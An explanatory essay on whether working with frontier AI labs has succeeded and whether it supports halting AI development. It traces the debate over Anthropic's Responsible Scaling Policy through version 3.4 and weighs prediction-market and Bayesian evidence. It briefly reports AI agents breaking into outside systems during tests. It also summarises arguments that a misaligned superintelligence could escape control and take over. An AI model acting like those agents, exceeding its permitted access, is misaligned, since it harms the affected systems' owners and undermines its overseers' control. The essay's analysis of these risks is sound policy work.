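# What a decade of working with frontier AI labs has delivered, and whether it supports the case for halting AI development

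## The two camps and what each expected from working with the labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Since about 2015, some people who fear that such models could cause a catastrophe have tried to make these companies safer by working for them, investing in them, testing their models and advising them on policy. Others with the same fear expect this effort to fail and want governments to stop frontier development instead.

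Part of the fear is misuse. A model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols would give many people a skill that few have today. The larger worry is that people could lose control of AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until a model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't reliably work out the model's aims from those numbers. If that process produced a superintelligence (an AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), it might pursue aims nobody chose, and people might be unable to stop it.

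The labs' leaders have granted much of this. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a policy paper from the campaign group ControlAI, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the odds of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at around 10–25%. Amodei's colleague Jared Kaplan told the US Senate there was enough evidence to prepare seriously for AI that transforms the world.

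Working with the labs has mostly meant taking a job in one. By August 2022, two of the biggest AI safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI. The blogger Scott Alexander found this odd enough to parody in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, which imagines Exxon and Greenpeace staff going to the same parties. Anthropic began in 2021 as a breakaway from OpenAI that promised to put safety first, and sympathetic investors paid for part of it. Outsiders have also tested models for dangerous capabilities, and some have helped design the labs' safety frameworks, the published policies that state which capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. People are still joining the labs. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

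### Reformists, abolitionists and the people between them

Reformists aim to make frontier labs safer while the labs keep developing AI, by working in or with them or through regulation. Abolitionists hold that frontier development should halt, at least until someone can show that it is safe. These labels describe what people work for, which is sometimes very different from what they would wish for.

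Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, drew the line more sharply in his October 2025 essay *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* He described a Camp A, whose members think superintelligence is inevitable (because of capitalism or China, for example) and therefore want their own company or country to build it first, and safely, and a Camp B, whose members don't want anyone to race for it. Members of both had signed the 2023 extinction statement. A 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and when Tegmark offered it to the chief executives of all the US frontier labs, none signed. He warned against inferring too much from a person's employer, though. Someone at a top company had told him he would sign if he didn't fear the professional consequences.

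Tegmark's readers objected, some of them to the title alone, which they thought would turn a disagreement into a feud. One complained that the scheme left out his position, which was to try hard for global coordination, prepare for a world that fails to coordinate, and not ask a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. An OpenAI employee declined to sign because nobody agrees on what "superintelligence" means, and because a ban might push development into secrecy. A reply essay, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, proposed replacing the two sides with two plans that the same person can support. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well if the race continues. According to the essay, Plan 2 received far more money, so Plan 1 might be the better use of the next dollar even for people who put more hope in Plan 2.

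Tegmark's division is weakest in its account of the camps' policies. He linked Camp A with corporate self-regulation and Camp B with binding standards like those for medicines. But the people who designed and promoted the labs' voluntary policies in 2023 repeatedly said that voluntary policies would not be enough and that they also wanted regulation. Many reformists therefore don't fit his description of Camp A.

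Many positions fall between the two camps. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander sorted a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous into five positions, from a total stop to no pause at all. One intermediate position was a "surgical" pause, in which the leading developers would wait to pause until just before dangerous systems arrive, when safety researchers would have the best models to study. Another was a pause that would last until a regulator was ready. Later, TIME's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* called for states to agree in advance to halt unsafe training once AI gets too close to escaping control, with government institutes judging how close is too close. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, recommends that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by a decade. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) questioned 17 people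 in AI safety and found more opposition to the field's standard views than he had expected.

### What the reformists expected

Reformists came to place their hopes in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a document that states what level of capability a developer can handle with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying models or building stronger ones. Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023, and in the same month METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general idea. METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, was then called ARC Evals.

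Its promises are conditional. For example, if tests showed that a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, the company would have to make sure, before putting the model to use, that no user inside or outside the firm could get that help. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. If it couldn't, it would avoid developing further models with that capability until its security was good enough.

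METR expected such voluntary commitments to be insufficient on their own but hoped they would serve as practice. It hoped that within months more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy, that outsiders would compare and criticise these policies, and that companies would work out the details by following them. Regulators could then adopt the practices and hire people experienced in them. METR also accepted that, in some scenarios, a company might continue if its rivals refused to slow down. The company would first have to exhaust its other options, including lobbying hard for regulation, and tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

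Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who had spent months promoting RSPs, made the political case that autumn. He declared an interest: his wife was Anthropic's president, and through her he had a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. (He later joined Anthropic himself.)

His premises were close to those of the abolitionists. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended) at between 10% and 90% if the technology arrived soon and on its current course. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause work on chips and algorithms as well as large training runs, possibly for decades. But he worried that a campaign for this might win only part of it. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A ban on large training runs might leave chips and algorithms free to improve, so that progress would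 leap forward when the ban ended. Loose rules might leave the field to careless people by driving careful ones out. He still guessed that a US law capping the size of training runs, with broad public support, would probably be good.

RSPs appealed to Karnofsky because people with different views of AI risk could accept them. People who thought catastrophe far-fetched, who expected the labs to solve the problems in time, or who cared most about keeping America ahead could all agree to a pause that takes effect only when tests show danger. He expected this broader agreement to make good regulation easier to get. Agreeing to pause under some conditions also didn't rule out adding others later. He recognized that governments might treat RSPs as sufficient, but he thought the risk was fairly low, because industry policy would serve as a minimum where voters wanted more, and a conditional pause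 was better than nothing where they didn't.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the design of RSPs, went further, estimating in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that very good policies could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. A commenter called that figure wild, arguing that a pause of a few years could hardly achieve so much. Christiano answered that he was assuming international regulation, and a much longer pause if the problem turned out to be very hard. He agreed that a durable, global and well-enforced pause that included hardware would reduce risk further, but he thought it politically difficult and didn't want it to be the only option. He also said he would have "significant reservations" if he believed RSPs made effective regulation harder to get.

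By mid-2024 these ideas had grown into something like a strategy, which Lawrence Chan, who had worked on the original METR proposal, reconstructed in *Have we already lost?* (April 2026). The first step was to gain time, mainly through RSPs and agreed red lines. The second was to build AI systems that could double or triple the pace of research, along with techniques, improvised if necessary, that could control systems that capable. The third was to use the AI systems' labour to develop technical and political solutions for superintelligence. Chan writes that many people hoped to "wing it" on the third step, which got the least attention.

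The plan rested on large assumptions. Its supporters thought a halt was out of reach for the time being, but that there might be enough political will for promises to stop later if AI became truly dangerous. They also doubted that humans could solve alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend) without help from AI. So they put people and effort into Anthropic, both as a place to do research and pioneer voluntary commitments and as "a seat at the table". They also steered talented people into evaluations, or "evals", which test for dangerous capabilities. Tests were needed to show when a promise to stop should take effect, and alarming results might help create political will.

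It is unclear how widely people held this plan. One of Chan's readers called it "the Constellation Plan", after a research centre in Berkeley, and said that Lightcone, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, had put much of its work into keeping other plans viable. Chan was also writing with hindsight. Anthropic had loosened its RSP by the time he wrote the second part of *Have we already lost?*, where he judged that companies' unilateral promises were unlikely to hold.

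### What the abolitionists expected

Opponents of RSPs in 2023 thought the policies had the burden of proof backwards. Miotti and Wasil argued that in other dangerous industries, a company must show that its activity is safe before it proceeds. Under an RSP, development continues until testers show that a model is dangerous. This approach relies on the tests catching every serious danger, which nobody could promise. No outside body enforced the commitments. The safeguards for the most dangerous systems also didn't exist, and Anthropic admitted that it didn't yet know what those systems would require.

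Miotti and Wasil also complained that RSPs did not require a company to say how it would respond to a dangerous result. That is a little unfair to METR, whose guide listed readiness to pause among the key components of a good policy. But the guide was not binding, and a company could publish a weaker policy under the same name. Miotti and Wasil proposed a global cap on training at 10²⁴ computing operations, roughly the scale of ChatGPT, with a single international institution doing any research above it. Developers working just below the cap would have to prove their systems safe.

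Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards, compared RSPs with ordinary risk management in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He pointed out that US nuclear regulators require a reactor design to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. RSPs contained no such figure, so nobody could say whether a lab that followed its policy was taking an acceptable risk. He thought the clause allowing a company to continue because its rivals were worse "kills commitments". He also doubted the promise of steady improvement, because he had seen no evidence that such frameworks get substantially better within a few years.

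The angriest criticism was about candour. Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe wrote in October 2023 that many safety advocates privately believed all progress towards human-level AI should stop, yet publicly praised RSPs. Politicians and investors then told campaigners for a halt that even the safety community disagreed with them. Leahy and Gabe called this lying. Several readers thought the word unfair. One replied that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign for $15 without deceiving anybody. That defence works for people who state both preferences openly, as Karnofsky and Christiano did that same month, but it is weaker for anyone who kept quiet about wanting a halt.

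Many abolitionists also object to the technology itself, and would do so even if a lab had a perfect RSP. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME that if the first attempt at superhuman AI fails, nobody will be left alive to learn from it. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the case at length. They argue that training favours systems that are good at reaching goals but doesn't let developers choose those goals. They think a superintelligence would almost certainly want something other than human welfare, would want the resources people live on, and would beat humans in the contest for them much as a chess program beats a human player. In *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a campaign page for the book, they apply this conclusion to any group, anywhere, that uses anything like current techniques. On this view, a scrupulously honest lab is nearly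 as dangerous as a reckless one, because neither knows how to build a superintelligence safely.

People who know the argument well still reject parts of it. A participant in the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2* listed some of the disputed points: whether an AI can be capable enough to be useful and still accept correction, whether capabilities are likely to jump suddenly, and whether an AI with even a slight regard for people might leave them room to live. Someone who is hopeful about these points has much more reason to value a careful developer.

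Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the companies should have no veto. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, they write that if a plan fails when Sam Altman of OpenAI refuses, "then it is no plan at all." They also argue that Altman could not do much by agreeing, because investors might replace him if he tried to close OpenAI, and a competitor would carry on if he succeeded. They want policymakers to take advice from people who know about chips, data centres and monitoring.

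They propose a treaty instead, since a ban in one country would let others continue the work. In notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they reject only keeping a future shutdown possible, because they doubt the danger will become much clearer before it is too late. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes Yudkowsky calling any result short of an effective shutdown treaty "a sad little consolation prize". People less certain than he is can also support a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers what governments should do if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%, and acknowledges that the political will for its proposal does not yet exist.

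Separately from their claim about the technology, abolitionists predict that labs will adopt safety reforms while these cost little, and weaken or drop them when keeping them would lose them money or competitive position. Felix de Simone, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US, drew this lesson from the climate movement's experience with Exxon. "We shouldn't trust industry," he told Transformer for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, and he included the labs that some safety advocates regard as the good ones.

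### Timeline

- **December 2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI researchers found Anthropic.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause on training systems stronger than GPT-4; *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) counts over 30,000 signatories.
- **29 March 2023:** TIME publishes Yudkowsky's call to shut down frontier AI development.
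- **May 2023:** Lab chiefs and leading researchers sign the extinction statement.
- **July 2023:** The White House announces voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its first RSP.
- **October 2023:** Safety advocates argue in public over conditional and immediate pauses.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- **May 2024:** Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, joins Anthropic.
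- **November 2024:** Donald Trump wins the US presidential election; his administration later revokes or opposes several earlier AI safety measures.
- **February 2025:** Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).
- **June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **September 2025:** Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
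- **October 2025:** Campaigners release the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- **Early 2026:** The US government designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute with the company.
- **April 2026:** Chan publishes his account of the 2024 plan.
- **July 2026:** The AI Futures Project publishes its plan to delay superintelligence to 2040.

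## Whether the prediction that commercial pressure absorbs reform can be tested

In early 2026, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on the LessWrong forum, gave a blunt version of the abolitionist forecast about labs. Ruthenis described companies that fund safety research, publish safety policies and publicly support regulation as long as they give up little by doing so. Once any of this gets in the way of building more capable models, Ruthenis argued, the company always drops it, and people inside find reasons why that was the responsible choice. On this account, the staff and the chief executive can all be sincere.

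This is a stark version of a more general forecast, which this section calls the absorption prediction. One reader replied that the same is probably true of good causes at any powerful organisation. That is a fair point, and it suggests that there are two predictions to test. Ruthenis makes the strong one, that no costly reform survives. The weak one is that costly reforms erode on average, and more often than cheap ones. Most people would expect the weak form to hold in any competitive industry, so confirming it would teach them little about AI labs in particular. The strong form is a much bolder claim and much easier to refute.

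### What would count against each form

Both forms depend on what "costly" means. Ruthenis ruled out steps too minor for a lab's leaders to care about, and steps that predictably brought publicity, funding or better products. That left one candidate, Anthropic's refusal to loosen the terms on which the US military could use its models. The dispute was still unresolved, so Ruthenis listed outcomes that would count in Anthropic's favour, such as losing the partnership at great cost and remaining a frontier lab.

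The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which many people saw as an attempt to punish or even destroy it. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, checked prediction markets for signs of damage. Traders' estimate of Anthropic's value at its stock-market debut fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. By that measure, the refusal cost Anthropic almost nothing, but the company couldn't have known that when it refused. A fair test has to use the cost that a company's leaders expected when they made the decision. Otherwise, a decision that risked heavy losses would count as a low-risk one just because it turned out well.

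A defender of safety work inside the labs told Ruthenis that the people building more capable models mind a late release far more than giving up 5% of their computing power. A critic answered that a safety team which never delays a release is mostly good publicity. If the defender is right, a lab can fund a lot of useful research without facing the choice Ruthenis describes. Delays are then a better test of the prediction than safety budgets, which are weak evidence either way.

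With cost understood in this way, these results would count against each view:

- One clear case would refute the strong form: a lab takes a safety measure that its leaders expect to be expensive, and keeps to it after the cost arrives.
- The weak form would fail if labs kept their expensive commitments about as often as their cheap ones, across a list that someone drew up before the outcomes were known. A single exception wouldn't matter.
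- The reformist expectation would suffer if labs reached the danger levels in their own policies and carried on without the safeguards, or loosened the promises shortly before they had to act on them. It would also suffer if labs full of safety advocates behaved no better than labs with few.

METR's exception for a company whose rivals refuse to slow down complicates the reformists' test. A lab that dropped a promise would still be following the reformist plan if it had first lobbied hard for regulation and warned the authorities, but not if it dropped the promise quietly.

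Promises and decisions should also be counted separately, because a company can break its promises and still make some costly decisions. Another person replying to Ruthenis claimed that whenever an AI company has promised to do something expensive for safety later, it has backed out when the time came. The writer allowed one exception, Demis Hassabis's choice to turn down higher offers for DeepMind and sell to Google with an ethics board. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly had more hope that a lab would take a particular stand now than that it would keep a promise to take one later.

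### Why a fair test is hard

There are only about five frontier labs. They hire from one another and respond to the same events, so two labs that act alike in the same month don't provide two independent results.

Outsiders often can't tell whether the conditions for a lab to act on a promise have been met. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, because models approached a threshold and no test could settle whether they had crossed it. Outsiders also can't always see when a lab pauses work, so an assessment made before the pause is disclosed would miss it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that in April the company had frozen all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model learns by trial and error, for roughly a month.

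A safety framework that works well may also produce no visible evidence that it works. If a lab finishes its safeguards before its models need them, it never has to pause, so outsiders can't easily tell it from a lab that never intended to pause.

People also reinterpret their past statements. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, recall that the company had committed to pause if its protections fell behind. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read it. After Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, Hubinger explained that he had been describing the policy's conditions at the time, not claiming that they would never change. The 2023 text did allow for revisions. But Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong,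 recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees told him that the policy would stop the company from backing out under pressure. Nobody can catch a company breaking a promise if it is treated as firm when critics question it but as provisional once it becomes expensive to keep.

The main obstacle to testing the prediction is that almost any restraint can be redescribed as good business. In August 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that they had paused parts of their training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security work. This seems to count against the strong form of the prediction, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, pointed out that both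 companies were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share offerings and now seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had noted similar timing in June, when Anthropic called for a slowdown days after reportedly filing to go public.

The commercial motive may well be real, but it would also have explained the opposite decision. If OpenAI had kept training, people would have attributed that to competition. Neither outcome can test an explanation that fits both. To be testable, the explanation has to include a forecast, for example that the companies will lift their pauses as soon as investors stop watching.

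Redescribing restraint as commercially motivated also weakens the case that this protects. If labs show restraint when it is profitable, reformers can try to make it more profitable through liability, customers' demands or the threat of regulation. In *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, written after the August pauses, Mowshowitz thought that even Anthropic had been giving safety less priority than its business interests over the next three to twelve months would justify. If he was right, reformers could achieve something without asking for any sacrifice.

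### What people forecast beforehand

Dated forecasts are the best protection against hindsight, and a few exist. In October 2023, Hubinger and Habryka argued over whether Anthropic's security commitments could force a pause. Habryka saw them as a checklist the company could simply complete. Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance of a pause, though he didn't know whether Anthropic would announce it, and he suggested a prediction market.

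Habryka set up a play-money market on Manifold, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments*, on whether that month's commitments would delay Anthropic's development of more powerful systems for at least a month. He and Hubinger would decide the answer together, consulting five listed people if they disagreed. Habryka said that if Anthropic rewrote its policy, stricter commitments would count as the old ones, but a mixture of changes would mean No, since the originals would then not have mattered much.

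Traders on Manifold put the chance of a pause at 35% soon after the market opened. The figure fell to 21% by February 2025, 11% by that October, and about zero by April 2026, by which time the old policy was gone. Habryka's scepticism held up well. The result is still only modest evidence that commercial pressure absorbs reform, because Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with putting in place the safeguards that its policy required for the first seriously dangerous models, and a lab that does so in time has no reason to pause. One trader raised the opposite worry, that Anthropic might stop for a month or two, make some token improvement and carry on. The trader put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems properly at only about 5%.

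The Metaculus forecasting question *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was No for all three. A related question asked whether a lab would announce a pause of any length on all training runs above some size before 2026. As the deadline approached, Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 0.1%. The terms of that question appear in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*.

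The August pauses surprised sceptics who had expected no restraint, but whether their forecasts were wrong depends on how each question was worded. A Kalshi contract would pay out if OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI paused work on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons before 2027. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed it at 13% in June 2026. On a plain reading, the August pauses met those terms. They would not have met the terms of the Metaculus question on large training runs, because neither company stopped all of its large runs. They would not have met the terms of Habryka's market either, because they were prompted by recent security incidents rather than the commitments of 2023.

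Duration may be a poor measure of a pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however many weeks that takes. By that measure, a two-week pause that meets the standard is better than a two-month pause that doesn't.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's record is harder to assess. After Anthropic loosened its policy, he asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A reader searched for where he had said so and found nothing in writing. Someone who had attended the LessOnline conference in 2024 then recalled that Yudkowsky clearly made several predictions of this kind there, during a long conversation with Anthropic staff in front of 30 or more people. Those who heard him have good reason to give him credit, but everyone else lacks the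 wording, his level of confidence and whatever else he predicted that day. Siméon Campos's 2023 warning about the exception for worse rivals is better documented, and competition was the reason Anthropic gave in 2026 for loosening the policy.

Yudkowsky also proposed counting only how things end up and ignoring promises and hopeful signs along the way. This sensibly guards against giving labs credit too early, but without an end date, no restraint could ever count against his view, because a lab might always abandon it later. Mowshowitz offered a fairer test in April 2026, promising to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at important cost. He did not specify how long the pause or how large the cost would have to be. Five months later, he called the pauses at both companies substantial, but nothing like what PauseAI would mean by a pause.

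### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh a dropped promise against a costly delay. The numbers here are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Suppose the weak form of the absorption prediction has even odds of being true. Suppose also that a lab would drop an important promise with probability 0.9 if the prediction is true and 0.5 if it is false, since companies abandon promises for other reasons too. Finally, suppose the probability of a costly voluntary delay is 0.2 if the prediction is true and 0.6 if it is false.

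If both things happen and they are independent, their joint probability is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 under absorption and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 otherwise. The probability of absorption then falls from 50% to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.30), or 37.5%. The dropped promise alone would have raised it to 64%. The delay more than cancels that increase because it is three times as likely without absorption, while the dropped promise is only 1.8 times as likely with it.

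Changing one input at a time moves the answer a good deal:

| Change | Probability of absorption |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| Labs drop promises with probability 0.7 even without absorption, because governments failed to regulate | 30% |
| The delay was largely good business, so absorption allows it with probability 0.5 | 60% |
| The strong form is on trial, and allows a costly delay with probability 0.02 | 6% |
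| The starting probability is 75% | 64% |
| A second lab's delay counts as a separate, independent event | 17% |

The third row shows the effect of interpreting the August pauses as mainly for investors. The pauses should then barely change a person's view, and the dropped promise outweighs them. The last row is probably a mistake here, because the two companies were reacting to similar incidents within weeks of each other.

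The assumption of independence is doubtful even for a single promise and a single delay. Leaders who drop a promise because a rival is close behind are also less likely to delay. If that lowers the chance of a delay after a dropped promise from 0.6 to 0.4 in the world without absorption, the answer rises to 47%. But leaders might instead replace a fixed rule with their own judgement and then use that judgement to slow down. If that raises the chance from 0.6 to 0.8, the answer falls to 31%. If we keep the original four probabilities but assume nothing about how the events are linked, the answer could be anywhere from 17% to 67%. Two events can't settle the weak form for either side. A delay that was really costly would count much more heavily against the strong form, so the dispute over whether the delays were costly matters a great deal.

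### From failed reform to a halt

Even if commercial pressure does absorb reform, it doesn't follow that a halt is the right aim. In 2026, the researcher known as davidad accepted that voluntary slowdowns could no longer lead to an international agreement, and concluded that racing was now the right move for most people alive today as well as for profit. Abolitionists agree with him that this kind of reform has failed, but conclude that AI development should be halted.

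Abolitionists need at least two more premises. One is that the danger is great enough to justify giving up or postponing AI's potential benefits. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject this premise in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objecting that Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with vague theory and parables instead of evidence. Someone who agrees with them could believe that labs drop every costly reform and be no more alarmed than if companies in any other industry did the same.

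The other premise is that a halt can be achieved. Success needn't be likely, since a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can be worth a lot of effort, but pursuing a halt has to be a better use of that effort than the alternatives. One alternative is binding regulation. If companies can't be trusted to restrain themselves, governments could restrain them without halting their work, as they do with airlines and drug makers. Abolitionists therefore also have to show that regulation short of a halt would fail.

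People disagree about what a halt would require. Anthropic has argued that frontier development needs a pause but that it can't pause alone, because less cautious developers would overtake it. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* replies that this ignores much of what a pause by one leading company might lead to. The prediction that commercial pressure absorbs reform implies that no lab would pause first, so a halt would be unlikely to start this way.

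Conversely, proof that costly reforms survive would not refute Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that even a scrupulous lab could cause a catastrophe. Habryka also wants Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a pause, but he thinks it would be odd for the company to do so merely because of an old promise.

If commercial pressure strongly absorbs reform, a halt would also be harder to win. Companies that abandon any safety measure once it threatens their position can be expected to fight a law that would end their main business, and they would have a lot of money to spend on that fight.

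## How the companies' written safety promises changed

Safety frameworks are public and dated, so anyone can compare a company's promises from one year to the next. Anthropic's RSP has the longest history. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and in the fifth it withdrew the policy's best-known promise.

### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) contains conditional promises that the company calls if-then commitments. In version 2.2 (2025), for example, Anthropic promised to apply safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if a model crossed a threshold called CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and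 use them. Anthropic then had to make the model robust against persistent attempts at misuse and protect its weights from thieves other than states.

Under the rule, Anthropic's staff first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one they had tested fully. If it was, they ran more thorough tests. Unless these showed that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed it. Staff then assessed the safeguards and tested the model again to make sure it didn't need the stricter protections of ASL-4. If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until they were, so crossing a threshold didn't automatically mean a pause.

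This partly answers Miotti and Wasil's complaint about the burden of proof, because doubt about a model's risk counted against it. In May 2025 the rule led Anthropic to activate ASL-3, because the company could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had implemented ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost. By then it had also supported a large laboratory trial but still couldn't show that the risk was high.

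### Versions 1.0 to 2.2

In version 1.0 of its safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever its safeguards fell behind. One reader noticed that "and/or" might let the company withhold a model from the public while it continued to build stronger ones. Evan Hubinger replied that the policy had separate conditions for training and for release. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was adopting its rules "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable of them. Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, point out that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it.

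The first version did not define ASL-4. Anthropic expected that safety measures written so far ahead would not last, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the main pledge but changed many of the rules around it. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the best ones changed too often. It raised the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six, to give teams more time to improve their methods. It dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold margin for further scaling, because nobody could estimate such a margin with confidence. It also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and began to require written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. Most of these changes look like lessons from a year of using the first version.

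The exception for emergencies also became much wider. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. The promise to pause now depended on what rivals did, but Williams and Freund think many people still took it as binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

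Two small revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. It then activated ASL-3 in May with ASL-4 still largely undefined. That month it also reduced the range of insiders the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had previously exempted only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, but it now exempted all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that a jailbreak (a way of bypassing a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to put a dangerous model in many hands, and that only a few employees could steal one anyway.

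That argument is reasonable, but twice within two months the company relaxed a requirement shortly before it would have applied. This is what we would expect if the weak form of the absorption prediction were true. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists as one of the old policy's failures that its requirements changed somewhat when they became inconvenient.

In the introduction to version 2.2, Anthropic still called the RSP a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By then, some of its staff were discussing a different kind of policy. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls discussions open to much of the staff as early as January 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company that month, began pushing for the rewrite in February.

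### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the company's pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It replaced the pledge with two lists, one of what Anthropic planned to do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it would keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The old policy had implied that ASL-4 would require defending model weights against the best-resourced attackers, but the new version only recommends this to the industry.

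The table compares the last version before the rewrite with version 3.0 and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | No training or release of models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards, with an exception for reckless rivals | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | The same, but the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases |
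| Security against states | Required for the most capable models, with details to follow | Recommended to the industry | Recommended to the industry |
| AI that does AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one set at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold: two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year | Replacement of all research staff, or a doubled rate of progress plausibly due to AI |
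| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Outside review | Input from experts | Required if a model is highly capable and the public report is heavily redacted | Also whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it |
| Who sees the full risk report | No such report | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |

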